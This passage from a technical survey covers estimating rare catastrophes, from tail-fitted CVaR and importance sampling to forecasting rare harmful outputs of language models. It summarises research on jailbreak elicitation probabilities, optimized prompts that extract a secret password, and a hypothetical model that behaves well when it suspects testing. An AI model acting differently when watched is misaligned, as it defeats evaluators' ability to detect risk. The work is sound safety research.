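Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, adjust the policy to reduce the CVaR calculated from the curve. The agent simulates many episodes, fits the tail and calculates CVaR. It then changes one parameter slightly and repeats the calculation to see whether CVaR falls. In several simulations, this method did better than using empirical CVaR. But each step needs a separate calculation for every parameter, so the method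 suits only policies with few parameters.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed that restriction in October 2026. They hold the threshold fixed during each step, which makes estimated CVaR a smooth function of the simulated losses. Standard software can then calculate how every parameter in a neural network affects the estimate, all at once. When no threshold passes the test of fit, the method uses empirical CVaR instead.

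They tested it on a trader who has sold an option on a share. The share starts at 100, and the trader owes money if its price is above 140 after 63 trading days. The price usually ends below 140, but about one simulated path in 40 contains a sudden jump. The trader buys and sells the share each day to offset the risk. Two otherwise identical networks learned to make these trades by minimizing CVaR at level 0.999, one with the empirical estimate and the other with the tail fit.

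The ordinary test used 100,000 new paths. The extreme test used 3,000 paths on which the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%.

| Loss | Ordinary, empirical CVaR | Ordinary, tail fit | Extreme, empirical CVaR | Extreme, tail fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

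The two policies performed almost equally well under ordinary conditions, but the tail fit reduced the average loss in the extreme test by more than 40%. The advantage persisted with between 50,000 and 400,000 training paths.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that overall risk doesn't fall by the same amount. The extreme paths make up only 0.1% of the total, so the improvement on them changes the average loss by less than 0.01. They also trained each kind of network four times. Both kinds ended up with about the same CVaR on validation data, although training with the tail fit reached that level faster and more steadily. The tail fit may therefore have had more effect on which market movements hurt the trader than on the overall size of the worst losses.

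The networks' training data also included extreme paths. Even 50,000 training paths would contain about 50 from the top 0.1%, all from the same simulator that produced the tests. The experiment shows that a tail fit can make better use of a few dozen extreme examples, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with none.

The way they estimate ξ also limits the answer. Their formula uses the average and the variance of the excesses:

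estimated ξ = ½ × (1 − average² / variance).

The method's estimate of ξ can never reach 0.5. If the losses came from the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1, where ξ is 0.91, the method would understate how heavy the tail is, however much data it used. This limit may do no harm for simulated share prices, but a designer should choose a different estimator for losses that a single event could dominate.

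### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, but it could still comply with some if users send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from the same test by measuring how close the model came to complying with each request.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so even a request that it nearly always refuses has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

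score = −log(−log p),

which rises as a harmful answer becomes more likely. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst request in a much larger set. In the terms of extreme value theory, this assumes that the scores have a tail with ξ = 0.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−9, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The tenfold increase in requests cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10^−4, the worst of 100,000 about 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 1.7%. The trend therefore predicts that some requests will eventually succeed, even though none in the test came close to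 succeeding.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. For each substance, they generated 100,000 requests, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual worst.

| Result | Straight-line tail | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
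|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst request's probability | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method made about half as many as the alternative.

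Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. But a user who wants harmful information would accept many other wordings, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

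They also forecast whether instructions from a developer, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, with average errors of 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the normal curve.

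The largest extrapolation in these tests was about a thousandfold. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting it further down. Real deployments can involve billions of requests a day, so a forecast from 1,000 requests would have to extrapolate about a millionfold. Even on a logarithmic scale, that is twice as far as anyone has checked, although Jones and colleagues suggest that it requires only slightly more extrapolation.

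### When the forecasts run high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain why these forecasts tend to be too high. They find that a bias remains even when the tail has exactly the assumed form. With ten scores and a deployment 10 times the size of the test, the forecast is on average as high as the worst score in a deployment about 22 times the size of the test. For deployments 100 and 1,000 times the size of the test, the corresponding figures are about 460 and 9,600 times.

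The bias comes largely from fitting the line as if the ten scores were exact and their ranks uncertain, when the chance variation is in the scores. This makes the line too flat, so it overestimates the score that one in a million requests would exceed. For a safety test, overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

The forecast is even higher if the scores' tail thins faster than an exponential, as a normal distribution's does. A heavier tail lowers the forecast and can cancel its default upward bias. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several scores on real chatbot conversations, including reply length and toxicity. The shape of the tail varied greatly between scores, and also with the size of the test, so no single correction would work for all of them.

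A more serious error occurs when the failures come from a rare kind of request that the test happens to miss. Suppose such requests make up a share ε of the total. The chance that a test of m requests contains none of them while a deployment of N contains at least one is

(1−ε)^m × [1 − (1−ε)^N].

If one request in 10,000 uses a new kind of attack, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment of a million will almost certainly include it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests. Even if those scores lie on a perfectly straight line, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes ordinary requests and the failure comes from the new attack.

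Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a language model that holds a secret password. Most of the prompts trying to extract it use ordinary tricks, but a few contain text that an algorithm has optimized to break the model. In one illustration, the forecast based on ordinary prompts corresponded to a 35% chance that the worst prompt would leak the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

Weather records can have the same structure. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012) explains the Venezuelan rainfall as a mixture of several types of storm cluster whose frequencies change with the seasons. A single curve fitted to the whole year blends these types, and the one that produces the worst storms may barely appear in the record.

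A test that contains no dangerous prompts gives the same results whether or not such prompts exist elsewhere, so adjusting the forecasts afterwards can't fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast failures in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error. This process alone can make the forecasts accurate by making the model fail more often, so they block any change that would raise the risk of an individual failure.

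On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced it less than 20-fold. Both methods made the probability of a leak from the worst prompt negligible, but the new one changed the model's ordinary behaviour far less. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid in which about one layout in 700 was full of traps. Its worst performance improved by a factor of 3.5. With a further correction to the forecasts, their squared error fell 52-fold.

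These are small experiments, with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters and an eight-by-eight grid. More importantly, the training pools contained the optimized prompts and the trap-filled layouts, so the tests used new passwords and new layouts but no new kind of danger. A developer who already knows about a rare kind of attack can use this method to make the model safer and its failures easier to predict. An attack nobody has thought of would be missing from both the training pool and the test.

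## Can rare catastrophes be simulated often enough to count them?

A designer with a simulator can run the system until it fails and count the failures instead of extrapolating from ordinary losses, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. The main obstacle is the number of runs this takes.

Plain simulation runs the system N times and divides the number of catastrophes by N. If each run has probability p of catastrophe, the count averages Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1−p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, so an error of ε requires

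N = (1−p)/(pε²).

Estimating a catastrophe's probability p to 10% accuracy takes about 100/p simulated runs, because the estimate needs about 100 catastrophes however rare they are. The running gamble would take 99,900 plays. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that failure rates in safety-critical systems can be as low as one in a billion. Estimating a rate that low would take 10^11 runs, or about three years at a thousand runs per second.

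### Causing the disaster on purpose

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the disaster is common, then corrects for having done so. Write p(x) for the ordinary probability of outcome x, q(x) for its probability under the new distribution, and D(x) for a marker that is 1 if x is a disaster and 0 otherwise. Then

P(disaster) = Σ p(x) D(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × D(x).

The second sum is an average over draws from q, with each disaster weighted by p(x)/q(x). It equals the true probability as long as q gives positive probability to every disaster that can happen under p.

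Suppose a simulator of the running gamble produces the loss of 500 in half of all plays. Each disaster has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each win has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 52 of 100 plays are disasters, the estimated probability is 0.002 × 52/100 = 0.00104. With 100 plays, the standard error is 10% of the true probability. Plain simulation needs about a thousand times as many plays for the same precision. The weighted plays also estimate the average loss. A disaster contributes 0.002 × 500 = 1 and a win contributes −1.998, so the long-run average loss is (1 − 1.998)/2 = −0.499, which matches the gamble's true average gain of 0.499.

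A simulator that produced the disaster every time would do even better, giving exactly 0.001 after one play. In general, the ideal sampler produces only disasters, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. Every weight would then equal the probability of disaster, so nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the answer.

Even the half-and-half version used the figure 0.001 to calculate the weights, so importance sampling can't reveal the odds of a simple gamble. It helps when a designer knows the odds of each contributing event but not how often those events combine to cause a disaster.

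In Corso and colleagues' test case, for example, a controller tries to keep a simulated pendulum upright for 20 steps while random pushes disturb it. In one version, the strongest push in each direction has a 1.6% chance at every step. A run's weight is the product of 20 ratios, each of which is a push's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the sampler. The pendulum's physics cancels out because it is the same under both sets of probabilities.

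Suppose the sampler raises the chance of the strongest leftward push to 16% and scales down the chances of the other pushes to compensate. A run with three such pushes has a weight of 0.1³ × 1.17^17, or about 0.015, while a run with six has a weight of about 0.000009. The weights spread further apart as runs get longer, and a few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the estimate.

### Learning where to look

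The cross-entropy method finds a good sampler by trial and error. It needs a score for how close each run came to disaster, and it repeats four steps:

1. Run the simulator many times with the current sampler and rank the runs by score.
2. Treat the worst tenth, say, as this round's failures, even if none of them is a real disaster.
3. Adjust the sampler to make runs like these more probable, counting each by its weight.
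4. Start again with the adjusted sampler, until the worst tenth are all real disasters.

The estimate then uses the weighted runs from every round. Corso and colleagues extended the method with a neural network that chooses each push based on the pendulum's current position and speed. They also tried several networks at once, each of which could specialize in a different kind of failure. The table shows the average error after 50,000 runs as a share of the true failure rate. That rate was about 1 in 40,000 with pushes from a fixed list and 1 in 51,000 with pushes of any size.

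| Method | Pushes from a fixed list | Pushes of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, one sampler | 51% | 52% |
| One network | 22% | 51% |
| Two networks | 18% | 10% |
| Four networks | 11% | 14% |

The best results are as accurate as this test could detect. Its "true" rates came from 5 million plain runs with roughly 100 failures, so they are accurate only to about 10%.

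The single network underestimated the true rate by 51% on average because the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the network tended to discover only one of these. Its estimates varied by only about 2% of the true rate across ten repetitions, so checking whether they agreed would not have revealed the error. Adding a second network fixed this, but the researchers already knew that there were two ways to fall. They also report that their methods failed in early trials where the sampler had to control many variables at once.

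The cross-entropy method works poorly when each run is scored only as a failure or a success. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem in 2018 with a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. That gave them too few falls to learn from, so they trained a network to predict the chance of a fall from a given starting position, using the falls of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often.

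They used the predictor for two tasks. One was failure search, which aims to find any failure at all, so the tester starts the agent from the positions with the highest predicted risk. This took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the typical humanoid agent, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated racing car. The median reduction across the agents tested was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car. Computing time for the humanoid search fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

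Estimating the failure rate is harder, because the sampler has to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find. Chance also affects what happens after the start, so even a dangerous position doesn't always lead to a fall. If position x has ordinary probability p(x) and leads to failure with probability f(x), the sampler with the smallest error chooses x in proportion to

p(x) × √f(x).

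A position that is 100 times as dangerous as another therefore gets 10 times the boost. Estimating the rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, of about 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but the method would miss a kind of failure that only appears once an agent becomes skilled. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a predictor that makes testing slower, but plain simulation would still rarely find a failure that the predictor fails to flag.

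### Approaching disaster in stages

Splitting leaves the odds in the simulator alone. It sets rising levels of danger, L₁ to L_K, with disaster at the top, and uses the fact that a run must pass each level to reach the next:

P(disaster) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_K−1).

At each level, the algorithm discards the runs that fell short and copies those that reached it, then lets the copies develop differently. If a one-in-a-million disaster lies beyond six levels and one run in ten passes each, 10% accuracy takes about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so more are needed if the copies stay too similar. Splitting can't help with the gamble in the running example, because there is no intermediate stage between winning 1 and losing 500.

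The danger score also has to identify the runs that are heading for disaster. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of a score that fails to do this. The study estimated how often extreme week-long heatwaves strike France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a simplified climate model fast enough to provide a reference set of 50,000 simulated summers.

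The algorithm usually scores simulation runs by their current temperature to decide which ones to copy. This works for extremes that last a season, but a mild week in July can come before an extremely hot one in August, so the algorithm kept copying the wrong runs. Its estimates levelled off at heatwaves that occur about once a century, so hotter ones wrongly appeared impossible.

Lancelin and colleagues instead trained an AI weather model on 100 years of PlaSim's output. At set times, the AI model forecast how each of 400 simulations would develop, and the algorithm copied those forecast to move towards extreme heat. These simulations matched the reference for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For once-in-10,000-year heatwaves, the method was more than 100 times as efficient on most measures, though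 for France the gain in the estimate's accuracy was closer to tenfold. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve to 400 ordinary simulations gave a range that contained the right answer but was up to four times as wide.

When the AI model was used alone, its 50,000 simulated summers gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that come every decade or so. It still ranked the physics-based runs well enough to determine which to copy, and the physics-based model produced the heatwaves that the researchers counted. A flawed model can therefore be used to select runs, provided a better model simulates the events themselves.

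### Rare outputs of language models

A developer can test an AI model in the same way, because they can run it on as many inputs as the budget allows. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, calls the task low-probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define it using a model M, a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no test C of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) is "yes" for a random input x from that distribution, when the probability is too small to measure by plain sampling.

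The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, and the rare event was the model predicting a particular next word or word fragment. The researchers used 4.3 billion samples per source to pick events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs of the model, in which plain sampling would almost always miss the event.

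One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the event. One version samples more often the words that make the event more likely, treating each position in the string separately. The other changes one word at a time and can find words that work only in combination. The first did better on the smallest models and the second on the larger ones.

The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and estimates how often they could take values that produce the event. The better of the two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so 65,536 recordings would yield about 4 billion artificial combinations. This version performed better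 than plain sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton argue that it is worth trying to estimate an event's probability even without finding an example of it. If a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash (a scrambled code), finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256.

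A more worrying case is a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps too rarely for any search to catch. An estimate based on the model's internal workings might still reveal the risk. It wouldn't have to be precise, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm should do so far more often than one that could cause it only by accident. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate, whereas importance sampling only supplies more examples of bad behavior to train against.

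However, when the center published the essay, its method had not beaten importance sampling in any experiment. The method's estimates also depend heavily on whether the features behind an action are independent. In the essay's example, an action counts as catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature drives each direction and is active 1% of the time, multiplying gives a probability of 10^−40. But if the features share a cause, the true probability could be as high as 1%. The method also needs an automatic detector that catches catastrophic actions without blocking useful ones, which the center acknowledges it doesn't know how to build.

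More recent work makes the idea look more feasible, though only for simple, untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that doesn't run any inputs through the network. It starts with the exact distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

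The method used about as much computing power as 5,695 samples would need, and it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling at those probabilities does worse than always guessing zero. The guarantees depend on the weights being random, and training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the learned structure from the remaining randomness, but leave this to future work.

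### Rare answers to a single request

Rare failures can come from random inputs or from randomness in a chatbot's answers to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

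To estimate these probabilities more cheaply, they altered a copy of each model so that it misbehaved more often. They sampled answers from the altered copy and weighted each harmful one by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered copy).

The two models were kept similar because large differences between them would make the weights very uneven. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

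The match is less reassuring for the rarest answers. When the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain only one on average, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Nobody could confirm that figure by plain sampling, and it could be too low, because the method would also give a very low figure if the altered copy rarely produced the kind of harmful answer that the original is most likely to give.

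Rewording a request often changed the estimate by orders of magnitude. For the same Phi-4 request, the most dangerous of 25 ordinary paraphrases had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times that of the original wording. The risk of one exact wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate the risk of a topic. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of their paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests in the 70% were new wordings of requests already represented in the 30%.

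The method needs access to the model's weights, and it inherits the mistakes of the automatic judge that labels answers as harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that does not need the weights. It cuts off a completed text at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that favours rare properties.

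Dorman and colleagues asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With the same number of generated words, their method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of the most extreme texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them surprisingly high probabilities. Readability is a graded score, so the algorithm could work gradually toward less readable text. For an all-or-nothing property, they say, someone must first devise a smoothly varying score that tracks it.

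### How to score an estimate of a rare event

Choosing the best of these methods depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

r − log r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, so the score penalises underestimates more heavily. But it is undefined when the estimate is zero, which often happens with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

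Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with a score that stays finite at zero. A setting, α, controls how much more heavily the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes the two about equally, and at α = 2 it is close to Wu and Hilton's score. It is a proper scoring rule at every setting.

They also introduced a method that applies splitting to a model's activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to ordinary activations, then moves towards the rare event in stages. On Wu and Hilton's test, it had the best score at α = 1.5 for the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation scored best because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events.

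A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but the overestimate results from a false independence assumption and could disappear in another model. The new method instead relies on an assumption about the tail, and it may count activations that no real input could produce. Parulekar and Liu present its estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a safety certificate. The true probabilities in this test are also uncertain, because even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which leaves a standard error of 48%.

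### What the simulator and the sampler must include

None of these methods can find a catastrophe that the simulator leaves out. If a programmer builds a simulator of the running gamble from 500 plays without a disaster, the simulated disaster has probability zero. Forcing it to happen in half the runs doesn't help, because each of those runs then has a weight of 0/0.5 = 0.

Smaller mistakes also carry through to the result. Suppose a crash requires three independent faults, and the simulator gives each one half its true probability. The simulated crash rate is then an eighth of the real one, and more runs only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Engineers can test some parts of the simulator separately, such as how well tyres grip on ice. But a simulator can reproduce years of ordinary driving perfectly and still lack a mechanism that matters only in disasters. Lancelin and colleagues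 make no claim about how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match the real climate's.

Even in a perfect simulator, the sampler has to reach every way the disaster can happen. In the pendulum experiment, the researchers could tell that the sampler had missed half of the failures because they had 5 million plain runs to compare with. For a disaster rare enough to need importance sampling, that comparison would usually require too many runs.

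A tester could add some ordinary runs to look for kinds of failure the sampler missed. If 50,000 ordinary runs turned up none, then by the rule of three the missed kinds could still have a total probability as high as 6 in 100,000, three times the pendulum's entire failure rate. To show that the sampler has missed no more than a tenth of a failure rate p, the tester needs about 30/p ordinary runs without a new kind of failure. That is nearly a third of the 100/p runs that importance sampling was supposed to avoid.

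## Does planning for the worst plausible distribution cover unseen events?

Rare-event simulation needs a distribution to simulate from, and any mistake in it carries through to the answer. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single distribution with a collection of plausible ones, called the ambiguity set. It then picks the action that minimizes

max E_Q[L], with Q running over the ambiguity set.

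The agent picks the action whose worst expected loss across a set of plausible distributions is smallest. It doesn't need the exact odds of a catastrophe, as long as the set includes the true distribution.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A set defined by mean and variance is useless after 500 plays of the running gamble that each gained 1. The sample variance is zero, so the only distribution that matches the sample is a sure gain of 1. Many newer ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within some distance, the radius, of the empirical distribution. Whether a ball includes distributions with unseen events depends on how the designer measures distance.

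### Four ambiguity sets after 500 clean plays

An agent that minimizes CVaR already plans for a worst-case distribution. CVaR at level α is the highest expected loss over all distributions that give each outcome at most 1/(1−α) times its original probability. At α = 0.99 that factor is 100. If the agent knows the gamble's odds, the disaster's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 1 = 49.1, the same CVaR as before. But after 500 plays without a disaster, the empirical distribution gives the disaster a probability of zero, and multiplying that by 100 leaves it at zero.

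The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, has the same problem. With P̂ for the empirical distribution, it is

KL(Q‖P̂) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P̂(x)).

KL(Q‖P̂) is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P̂ rules out. The ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r therefore contains only reweighted versions of what the agent has seen, however large r is. After 500 plays without a disaster, it contains only the distribution with a sure gain of 1. If one of the 500 plays had been a disaster, a ball with r = 0.006 would allow disaster rates of up to 0.86%, so the method starts to guard against disasters only after the first one. Entropic risk behaves the same way because it equals the highest value of E_Q[L] − KL(Q‖P̂)/β over all Q.

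Swapping the two distributions fixes this. The reversed divergence is

KL(P̂‖Q) = Σ P̂(x) log(P̂(x)/Q(x)),

which adds up only the outcomes on record, so Q can place some probability elsewhere. Write q for the total probability that Q gives to everything unseen. With a clean record the sum has a single term, −log(1−q), and the condition KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r becomes

q ≤ 1 − e^(−r).

With r = ln(20)/n, this becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% bound for a record with no disasters, which is 0.6% for 500 plays. The two agree because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, when outcomes are discrete the reversed ball contains exactly the distributions that make the observed data sufficiently likely. At this radius, that means at least 5% as likely as under the best-fitting distribution.

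The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far. A ball of radius ε therefore includes distributions that shift a probability of ε/d to an outcome at distance d. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proposes such balls partly because divergence balls often leave out distributions that matter. In the gamble, a loss of 500 is 501 away from a gain of 1, so a ball with ε = 1 allows the disaster a probability of up to 1/501, or about 0.2%.

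| Ambiguity set after 500 clean plays | Highest probability of losing 500 | Worst average if the disaster costs 500 | Worst average if it costs 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, any level | 0 | gain of 1 | gain of 1 |
| KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r, any r | 0 | gain of 1 | gain of 1 |
| KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ ln(20)/500 | 0.6% | loss of 2.0 | loss of 29,900 |
| Wasserstein, ε = 1 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

The designer still has to specify how large an unseen loss could be. In the reversed KL ball, the worst distribution puts the whole 0.6% probability on the largest loss the designer has listed as possible. If the designer sets no limit, the worst-case average loss is infinite.

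With a Wasserstein ball, the radius needed to include the true gamble still depends on how severe the disaster is. For a fixed radius, the worst average stays the same whatever the severity, because a larger disaster gets proportionally less probability. The true gamble lies at a distance of 0.001 × 501 = 0.501 from a sure gain of 1, so the ball with ε = 1 contains it. If the disaster lost 5 million, the distance would be about 5,000 and the ball would exclude the true gamble. A designer who doesn't know roughly how bad the disaster is therefore can't tell whether ε = 1 is generous or far too small.

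The designer also has to specify which actions could lead to the disaster. Suppose the agent has tried the safe option 500 times too, and it always paid 0.4. If the reversed KL ball also allows a loss of 500 from the safe option, the safe option's worst-case average is a loss of 2.6, compared with 2.0 for the gamble. The Wasserstein ball subtracts ε from both averages. Either way, the robust agent takes the gamble, as an agent that trusted the record would. It refuses the gamble only if the designer knows, from something other than the record, that the safe option cannot lead to the disaster.

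### Robust decisions over many steps

A robust Markov decision process extends the idea to reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The robust version places an ambiguity set around those probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) centres the set on a training environment, such as a simulator, to represent how the real world might differ from it.

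Designers usually give every combination of state and action its own separate set. The agent can then work backwards one step at a time, as in an ordinary Bellman update:

worst expected loss = immediate loss + γ × max E_Q[worst expected loss from the next state].

In the delivery van example, if the designer thinks that the 10% chance of reaching the icy bridge and the 1% chance of crashing there might each be half a percentage point too low, the worst expected loss on the bridge is 0.015 × 500 = 7.5. On the road leading to the bridge, the worst expected loss is 1 + 0.9 × 0.105 × 7.5 = 1.71, up from 1.45.

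Separate sets make the calculation easy but can make it too cautious, because they let every step go as badly as possible at once. Suppose the van's crash risk on each of its 100 stretches of road is estimated at 0.5% but could be as high as 1%. The robust calculation uses 1% for all 100 stretches, which raises the risk for the trip from 39% to 63%. That is reasonable if a single cause, such as worn brakes, would raise every risk together. If the errors on different stretches are unrelated, they are very unlikely to all be in the same direction.

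### States that training never reaches

Even if the ambiguity set includes an unseen state, the agent may not know what to do once it gets there. Lu and colleagues prove that this can make robust learning impossible.

Their example has a good state, which pays 1 per step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius ρ, which lets up to ρ of the probability move to any state. In the worst case, then, the agent falls into the bad state with probability ρ. One of two actions there is more likely to return it to the good state, but the agent can't learn which one because it never visits the bad state in training.

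Lu and colleagues define regret as the total amount by which the agent's worst-case return falls short of the best achievable. For any learning algorithm, in at least one version of the problem, regret over K episodes of H steps grows in proportion to ρHK, so the average shortfall per episode does not shrink with more training.

Making the bad state reachable in principle doesn't help much. If the agent enters it with probability 2^(−H) per step, or about 1 in 10^15 when H = 50, it needs exponentially many episodes to learn anything there. Lu and colleagues also report a flaw in the proof of a 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues, which claimed efficient learning when training can reach every state.

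The difficulty disappears if the designer can start the simulator in any state. A car that never skids in ordinary simulated driving can still learn to steer out of a skid if the designer starts some episodes with the car already skidding. This requires the designer to think of skids and the simulator to model them correctly.

Lu and colleagues also identify a class of problems in which ordinary interaction is enough. They assume that the worst state has a value of zero, meaning that the agent can expect no further reward from it in the worst case. The worst distribution then moves probability ρ from the best next states to this worthless one. The resulting value is (1−ρ) times the average over the worst 1−ρ share of next states, which is a CVaR-style calculation on states that training does reach. The agent doesn't need to learn anything about the worthless state, because no action there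 is better than any other.

This assumption suits a catastrophe in the strict sense, such as the destruction of a robot. It also settles the severity in advance, since the catastrophe costs exactly the rewards that the agent would otherwise have collected. It suits a skid less well, because what the driver does next matters a great deal. When the assumption holds, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best robust policy is of the order

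min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. A larger ambiguity set therefore needs less data. At every step the worst case includes a chance ρ of losing everything, so rewards more than about 1/ρ steps ahead hardly count.

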